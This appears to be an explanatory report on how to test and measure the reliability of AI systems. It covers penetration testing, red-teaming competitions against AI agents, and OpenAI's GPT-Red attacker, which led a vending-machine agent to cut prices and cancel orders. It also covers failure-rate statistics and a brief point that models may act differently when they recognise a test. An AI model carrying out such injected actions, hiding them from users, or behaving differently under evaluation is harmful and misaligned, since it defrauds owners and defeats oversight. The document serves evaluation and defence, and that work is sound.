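Later work suggests that models can already partly notice when a problem can't be solved. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often answer unsolvable ones anyway. If so, developers may be able to reduce such answers by changing what they reward. The 2026 paper on efficient reasoning reports an improvement of this kind from rewarding models for reasoning efficiently.

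An ordinary program can check a claim form for blank fields, so the insurer doesn't have to rely on the model to notice them. Missing facts are harder to detect in free text, where the facts needed depend on the question. The insurer can still build its own test by taking complete, real customer requests, removing one necessary fact from each, and counting how often the assistant asks for it.

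## Penetration testing and red teaming

Suppose the insurer buys an AI agent to settle small claims. The agent reads customers' emails and repair invoices, looks up their policies, and can pay out up to £1,000 without human approval. Tests of the underlying model can't show whether a stranger could get money out of this system, because that also depends on the agent's tools, its permissions and the payment software. The insurer can find out more by hiring people to try to steal from it.

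A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack on a system, carried out to find weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes it as a way of gaining assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it with "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might".

### The stages of a test

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from 2008, divides penetration testing into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing begins, the insurer's managers approve the test in writing and agree on rules with the testers, such as which systems they may attack, when and how. They also set goals, such as making the agent pay a claim on a policy that doesn't exist.

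In the discovery stage, testers gather information. On an ordinary network, they look for machines that respond and identify the software running on them, then compare what they find with databases of known weaknesses. With the claims agent, they would also want to know what it reads, which tools it can use and which actions need a person's approval.

In the attack stage, testers check whether the suspected weaknesses are real. A successful attempt often gives them only a little more access or information, so they go back to the discovery stage. Most penetration tests look for weaknesses that do more damage together than any of them could alone. For example, the claims agent might accept new bank details without checking them, and the payment software might not compare the account holder's name with the customer's. Either fault may look minor, but together they could send a customer's money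 to a stranger.

Testers keep logs throughout and finish with a report that describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends repairs. The insurer then makes the repairs, and the testers repeat the attacks that worked.

Testers can start with no inside knowledge of a system, partial knowledge or full knowledge. In NIST's outsider scenario, they get little more than the network addresses they may attack. In its insider scenario, they get the access and information of an employee, or sometimes an administrator. With full knowledge, they can also read the design documents and the code. A test without inside knowledge shows how far a stranger might get in the time allowed, but the testers spend much of that time learning things the insurer could have told them. *Penetration testing*, a guide from Jisc, which runs the UK's university network, advises fixing the obvious problems before paying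 outsiders to look for the rest.

Penetration tests need experts and can damage live systems, so NIST suggests that testing a network once a year may be enough. Annual testing is infrequent for an agent whose supplier changes the model every few weeks.

### Scans, benchmarks and red teams

A vulnerability scan is an automatic check for known weaknesses. The possible weaknesses it reports are often false alarms, whereas a penetration tester confirms a weakness by exploiting it. The payment card industry's security standard requires both, according to Jisc.

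A fixed benchmark runs the same stored attacks against every system. This makes comparisons cheap and repeatable, but leaves out attackers who adapt.

In AI, red teaming means any deliberate attempt to make a system behave in ways its developer or owner doesn't want. Red teamers may test whether the system gives dangerous advice, reproduces copied text or allows theft. They may imitate a user who wants help that the developer forbids, as in a jailbreak, or a third party, as in prompt injection. Red teamers often need a person or another model to judge whether a response broke the rules, whereas penetration testers can usually tell whether they have broken into a server.

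### What changes with AI

A flaw in ordinary software tends to cause the same failure every time someone sends the same input. The same attack on a language model may fail nine times and work the tenth, which makes it harder to check a repair. Suppose an attack on the claims agent used to work half the time. If it now fails ten times in a row, the repair has almost certainly helped, because ten straight failures against the unrepaired agent would happen only about once in a thousand cases. But if the attack used to work one time in 200, ten failures are almost no evidence, because all ten attempts would fail against the unrepaired agent 95% of the time.

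A programmer can often fix an ordinary flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a model's tendency to follow planted instructions cannot be fixed this way. Its developer can train it to resist known attacks, but others may still work. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, describe a growing view that prompt injection can be contained but is unlikely ever to be eliminated. The insurer could contain it by lowering the payment limit or having staff approve every change of bank details, which would help even when an attacker has fooled the model.

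Testers also have to attack the software around the model, because a bad output does damage only if something acts on it. OpenAI has worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to find and fix vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a finished product with its own tools and permissions.

### Three ways to state the result

The attack success rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The rate per target after k attempts is the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, this rate is

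1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that resists 99.5% of attacks has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

Comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts can be misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival one. For its own method, the study picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, but for the rival it used only one response. If each response had even a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, and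 83% of the requests produced at least one response that counted as a success. In an earlier evaluation with a slightly different judge, the best of 17 specialised methods had scored 88% on this model.

Errors by the judge can also create false differences. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

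Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

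The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Some targets are harder than others. If attacks work 5% of the time in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest, the average is still 0.5% per attempt, but 200 attempts on each scenario will break only about 10% of them, rather than the 63% that the formula predicts. Attackers also learn from their failures. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, compared an automated attacker that could see its earlier results with one that started afresh each time. Given the same number of attempts, the first succeeded more often, especially when that number was large.

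A third way to state the result is by the time, money or skill an attack requires, which a success rate alone does not show. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average. If each costs £2, a success costs about £400, which is worthwhile if the agent can pay out £1,000 but not if its limit is £300. If the insurer closes an account after three failed attempts, each account gives the attacker only about a 1.5% chance, so the attacker also needs about 67 accounts on average for one success.

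Testers often measure the effort an attack requires in hours. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's first public competition, in 2024, participants broke some models within minutes. Others took many hours, though skilled participants could usually break them within about a day.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan also ran the two competitions that supply most of the public evidence on attacks against AI agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report on the larger one, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, on a later one:

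| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | March 2026 |
| Length | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the larger competition, agents had simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants tried to make them break the rules, for example by leaking a patient's records. Every model broke the rules at least once in every kind of scenario it faced. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%, probably because it divides by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. This average was 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

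The team then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single attack was enough to break 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough to break nearly all of them for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so the figures apply only to an attacker who already has a good collection.

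The later competition covered only hidden instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and also keep its final reply from revealing this to the user. But participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is seldom true of real attackers. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall attack success rate could be reported as either 3.2%, the share of all attempts that succeeded, or 12.8%, the share of successes among the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response.

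The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how inaccurate the simple formula can be. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. With an independent 0.5% chance of success per attempt, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. For several other models, successes also came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found something that worked and reused it.

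An attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed against the model they had originally broken.

#### Transfer and capability

In the same reruns, attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI, a partner in the research, highlights the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Zou and colleagues found it too, and found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. If the insurer buys a second agent to check the first, it should therefore prefer one built on another company's model.

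More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a difficult science test was −0.31, which could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. The developer and its training methods seem to matter more than capability, so the insurer can't rely on a model's general test scores instead of testing it with attacks.

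The absolute rates depend heavily on who took part. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Four of these groups each came entirely from a single participant. Without those four people, the models might have looked noticeably safer.

In a later competition, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, attack success rates per attempt for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These rates can't be used with the earlier ones to show a trend because the scenarios and participants were different, but the gap between the best and worst models is still wide. In October the company opened a $300,000 contest on prompt injection. Its chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents now takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot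 did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. A falling success rate could therefore partly reflect a shortage of skilled attackers.

### Automated red teaming

Developers increasingly use AI systems as attackers. In July 2026 OpenAI published results from GPT-Red, a model it trained for this purpose and doesn't release. The training method, self-play, sets an attacking model against several defending models that learn at the same time, so each side faces stronger opponents as the other improves. The attacker earns a reward when a permitted attack succeeds. A defender earns one only when it resists the attack and still completes its original task, so that it can't earn rewards by refusing to do anything.

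Early experiments with a single defender often went wrong because the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks that worked against it. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to study each one and adapt.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a test in which the system attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the later competition and succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as GPT-Red was, roughly matched the human figure when it could write only one attack, and did much better when it could try attacks on the target first. Success therefore depends on access to the target as well as the attacker's skill. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't show GPT-Red to be better than people at everything, since people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it would not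 consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement.

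OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, the version called Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. But GPT-5.6 failed on between 11% and just under 50% of attacks in harder sets of attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of its training. The measured failure rate of essentially the same model therefore depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes.

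#### Many attacks or one attack many times

Automated testers can produce thousands of successful attacks, but these may be variations on a few ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers from three universities in Canada, China and Sweden. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each set separately and tested both versions with three new attacks.

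The larger collection of attacks, PISmith's, gave the weaker defence. In its worst result, the model trained on it failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. The researchers think both tools kept reusing what had already worked, even though their developers rewarded differences in wording. The eight-task difference could partly be chance, and the researchers chose the tasks because the original model was weak on them. But the larger collection also did worse in two of the other three set-ups.

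Damianakis and Psounis point out that the attack success rate measures how often a system breaks, but not in how many ways. They cite a comparison in which an attacker that concentrated on refining successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that concentrated on exploring had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. They therefore want testers to report which kinds of attack they tried and which succeeded, as well as the success rate and the number of attempts.

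Test results also depend on chance. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran an automated tester 28 times against GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Outcomes varied eightfold with the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. An insurer that runs such a tool once may find little only because of the seed it used.

### How much a clean report is worth

If 0.5% of attacks on the claims agent succeed, independently of one another, all 200 attempts in a test will fail 37% of the time. The testers may also have missed an entire kind of attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general automated attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but withstood one restricted to a single technique in only 36%. Since a real attacker needs only one technique that works, leaving techniques out of a test can overstate a system's security but never understate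 it. Real attackers also ignore the test's agreed scope and dates, and they may attack a newer version of the agent than the one tested.

A more hostile criticism is that red teaming can be done for show. A company can choose an easy scope, hire inexperienced testers and then advertise that experts have attacked its product. Buyers can have trouble telling good tests from bad ones. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, found market failures at the beginning and end of engagements that left clients with ambiguous and inconsistent services. Testing AI models adds conflicts of interest. OpenAI built GPT-Red, chose its tests and reported how well its own models did. AI developers helped sponsor both competitions, although the organisers concealed the models' names from participants.

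Red teaming can also make systems look worse than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a study that reported that attacks succeeded over 80% of the time in that category. Only one of the ten would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules if a model had complied.

The best defence of red teaming is that it finds real faults. The vending machine's owner learned that a stranger could change its prices, which is true regardless of how often the attacks succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism because a single example proves that a failure is possible. However, finding a fault makes the system safer only if the owner repairs it, and a company that runs the exercise for show can ignore the report.

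Red teaming can also rank systems, even when the absolute rates mean little. If the same people attack every model in the same scenarios, much of what distorts the rates affects all the models alike. In the later competition, the order of the models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and the main differences persisted when the team reran the successful attacks, though some positions changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the worst model in the competition, but in the reruns 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% against Nova 1 Premier. The insurer could reasonably use such a ranking to avoid the weakest models, but not to choose between two with similar results.

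A serious test that fails to break a system gives a rough lower bound on the effort an attacker would need. If three skilled testers with full knowledge of the claims agent can't break it in two weeks, a stranger with less skill and no inside knowledge will probably need longer. This bound is only an estimate, and it can drop suddenly when someone publishes a new attack or builds a better automated attacker. A successful test gives a firmer upper bound. If the testers obtained a false payment in six hours, the insurer knows that six hours can be enough.

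For these reasons, a report of "no successful attacks" gives the insurer too little to act on. The insurer would learn much more from a report that three testers with full knowledge spent 30 working days and made 2,000 attempts on six goals without ever obtaining a payment of more than £200, along with a list of the kinds of attack they tried. It could then compare the testers' effort with what a thief stands to gain.

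## Failure rates over time and how much testing they need

A penetration test of an insurer's claims system lasts a few weeks, but the insurer may use the system for years. Most tests of AI models report only the share of cases a model gets wrong, so the insurer has to work out how many failures that means in a month or a year.

The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of time or use, such as per hour or per million miles. The mean time between failures is the average time a system runs from one failure to the next, which equals one divided by the failure rate if that rate is constant. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails when it is called on to act. Engineers use this measure for equipment that rarely has to act, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

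The fraud model acts once per claim, so its error rate is a probability of failure on demand, which was 3.25% for the invented mix of claims used earlier. If 500 claims arrive evenly over each day, the model fails about 16 times a day, or once every 89 minutes on average. If the share of adversarial claims triples, the error rate rises to about 5% and the mean time between failures falls to 58 minutes. If a storm instead doubles the number of claims without changing the mix, the probability of failure on demand stays at 3.25%, but the mean time between failures halves to 44 minutes. The probability of failure on demand, the failure rate and the mean time between failures therefore all depend on the operational profile as well as on the model.

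Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, convert failures per input into failures over time with the same formula as for repeated attacks. With a failure probability of p per input and K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ

Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the first day. Its failures look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. If the failure rate is constant, a system with a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours has only a 37% chance of running that long without a failure (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37), though people often misread the mean as the time a system will run before it fails.

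*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies these measures to AI services, using the status records that companies such as OpenAI publish. Status pages list outages, so a mean time between failures calculated from them doesn't count wrong answers the service gave while it was running.

### The rule of three

Serious failures are often so rare that a test finds none, but this doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

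(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

Suppose the insurer counts approving a claim on a policy that doesn't exist as a serious failure. Staff check 3,000 claims and find no such failure, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At 500 claims a day, the claims model could still fail this way once every two days. To show that it fails less than once a year, staff would need about 550,000 claims without a failure, or three years' worth. For any period, testers need about three times as long without a failure, so showing that one happens less than once a decade takes about three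 decades.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would also depend on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The rule also needs independent trials that match the operational profile. Three thousand near-identical windscreen claims give much less evidence than 3,000 varied ones, and a test set without fraudsters gives no bound on failures that fraudsters cause. If the developers retrain the model halfway through, the count, strictly speaking, restarts from zero.

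### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety equipment in civil aircraft must average less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years.

Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from how much it has improved as programmers removed bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program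 would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. Each kind of argument became limited as the requirement became stricter, and combining them still often fell short by several orders of magnitude. Society then had to choose between going without such systems, accepting limited confidence in them, and openly setting a less strict requirement, at least in their early years.

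Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject some engineers' view that nobody should ask for failure probabilities for design faults because nobody can supply them. They also reject others' use of this argument to defend certifying software by the practices its developers followed. They argue that the two camps disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, and can't settle that without estimating how often accidents happen. This seems right, although it doesn't make the estimates any easier to get. They also deny ever having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

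Driverless cars have a less extreme target than aircraft, but still a hard one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far they would have to drive to show that they match the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, they would need 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

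That figure assumes a perfect record. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to cause about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries and crashes are much easier to study because they are more common. A few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a car matched the human rate.

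### Ways to need less testing

Engineers usually know something about a self-driving car before they test it. They may have proofs about parts of the system, a record from similar systems, or a simple backup that can stop the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, turn such knowledge into a prior probability and update it with the results of road tests. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method assigns the other 10% to the car being only just worse than human drivers, because that possibility takes the most miles without a failure to rule out.

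The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The number of miles without a death that this takes is

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Here θ is the prior confidence, p is the human death rate and ε is one hundredth of p. The method requires 69 million miles when θ is 90%, a quarter of the RAND figure, and 476 million when θ is 10%. The reduction comes entirely from the prior, so a regulator who doubts the engineers' 90% has no reason to accept the 69 million. Once deaths occur, the method requires far more miles than the RAND analysis. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's 5 billion.

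Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much more driving is needed after a software update, once the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the engineers' belief that the new version is no worse is weaker than the direct confidence they had in the old one.

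Faster testing helps some systems far more than others. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion target if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs the system receives in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

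A system that receives few inputs has few chances to fail in ten hours, so a higher chance of failure per input is acceptable. This doesn't help flight controls, which receive at least ten inputs a second. A computer could probably run the fraud model on three years of claims in an afternoon, but investigating half a million claims to find the right answers would take far longer. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computers had made very long tests possible, so the main doubt had similarly shifted to whether the test equipment and the program that judged the answers could be trusted.

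Simulation can also concentrate on rare events. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. Testers skip the uneventful miles and simulate only that situation, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2 of 1,000 runs. The estimated rate is 0.002 ÷ 100,000, or two collisions per 100 million miles. This estimate is accurate only if the 1 in 100,000 figure is correct and the simulated pedestrian behaves realistically. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people caused these crashes, they can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

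Redundancy could improve reliability the most, but the gain depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, this is one system failure in about 90 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system's chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

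Testing can't easily rule out that redundant programs will fail together. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably find none, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently. Redundancy may still prevent many failures, but it doesn't prove how reliable the system is. The assumption of independence is at least as doubtful for AI models, since developers often train them on much of the same data.

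The frequency of common events can be used to estimate the frequency of rare ones. Companies that test driverless cars with a human at the wheel record how often the human takes over, and this rate usually falls over time. Zhao and colleagues think extrapolating this trend is useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. Fewer takeovers may mean the car has improved, or that its drivers have come to trust it and intervene less. Using injury counts to estimate deaths has a similar weakness. US drivers had about 71 reported injuries per death in 2013, but nobody knows whether that ratio holds for driverless cars.

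A company can also limit the harm while the evidence is weak by starting with a few cars and adding more as safe miles accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions this among current approaches. Starting small exposes fewer people to an unsafe car before anyone discovers the problem, though it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed.

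### 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. These are the rates per million miles:

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
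| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US law requires, and the human figures come from police records. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, which is fair for measuring the effect on today's roads but a low standard for a machine.

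Waymo's mileage is now almost exactly the 275 million in the RAND study, but Waymo itself considers it too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. The RAND figure also assumes an unchanged car, while Waymo pools miles from many software and hardware releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Pooling is reasonable, but the total might not reveal a bad release. The 95% reduction implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If one release had driven 10 million miles at twice the human rate, it would have added about 4 crashes, and the overall reduction would still be 88%. The record also includes almost no driving in snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

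*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the general result. The researchers took 1,692 official reports covering 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, as well as incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or occurred with a person driving. This left 736 crashes involving several companies. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of the crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

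The judgement about reporting is subjective, and the companies supplied the descriptions. The results also varied by city. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but only for injury crashes and over a longer period. Part of the gap may arise because IIHS used human crash rates for whole urban areas, whereas Waymo weighted them towards the streets its cars use.

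Other companies' failure rates can't be compared. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that people would probably have reported, but neither company published its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a crash. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. The cars failed together for the same reason, so the millions of ordinary miles before that evening were not independent trials of how the fleet would behave in a blackout.

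### A sepsis model in use

The record in hospitals is less favourable. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital, and found an area of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct.

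The same hospital had already switched off the alerts in April 2020. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising too many false alarms. Mishra and colleagues compare this kind of drift to rapid ageing. The software stays the same, but its failure rate rises because the inputs have become less like the training data.

In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Epic has since released a new version that hospitals can fit to their own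 patients, and these results don't cover it.

Records like these come from real conditions with real consequences, which no benchmark can offer, but using a system can hide its failures. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and sepsis never develops, the alert may be recorded as a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem in a car whose safety monitor applies the brakes. A safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to simulate what would have happened without it. They also show that a failure log that doesn't distinguish between types of failure, such as missed dangers and false alarms, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

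The insurer has this problem with every claim it pays, because investigators check only the claims they receive, and a fraud that the model approves may never come to light. If the number of known failures falls, the model may be catching more fraud, or fraudsters may have become better at avoiding detection. To find out which, the insurer can investigate a random sample of paid claims. If investigators could recognise every fraud, finding none in a sample of 300 would put the fraud rate among that month's paid claims below about 1%. The insurer would need a new sample the next month because the mix of claims may have changed, and no sample can include future attempts at fraud.

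## Why reliability cannot be assessed completely

A complete assessment of an AI system would establish, for every input and condition it will meet, whether it does what people require of it. The argument that nobody can carry out such an assessment has six premises:

1. Nobody writes down the whole requirement.
2. There are too many possible inputs to test.
3. Tests take place under some conditions, and use brings others.
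4. An attacker can choose an attack after the tests are over.
5. The right answer is sometimes unknown or wrongly recorded.
6. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Any one of these reasons is enough to leave an assessment incomplete. Each is also open to a good objection, and some of the objections are correct for particular systems.

### 1. Nobody writes down the whole requirement

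The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the measures against attack must cover planted training data and adversarial inputs where appropriate. The article sets no thresholds, so if one medical model loses 2 points of recall on blurred scans and another loses 20, both suppliers can call their level appropriate.

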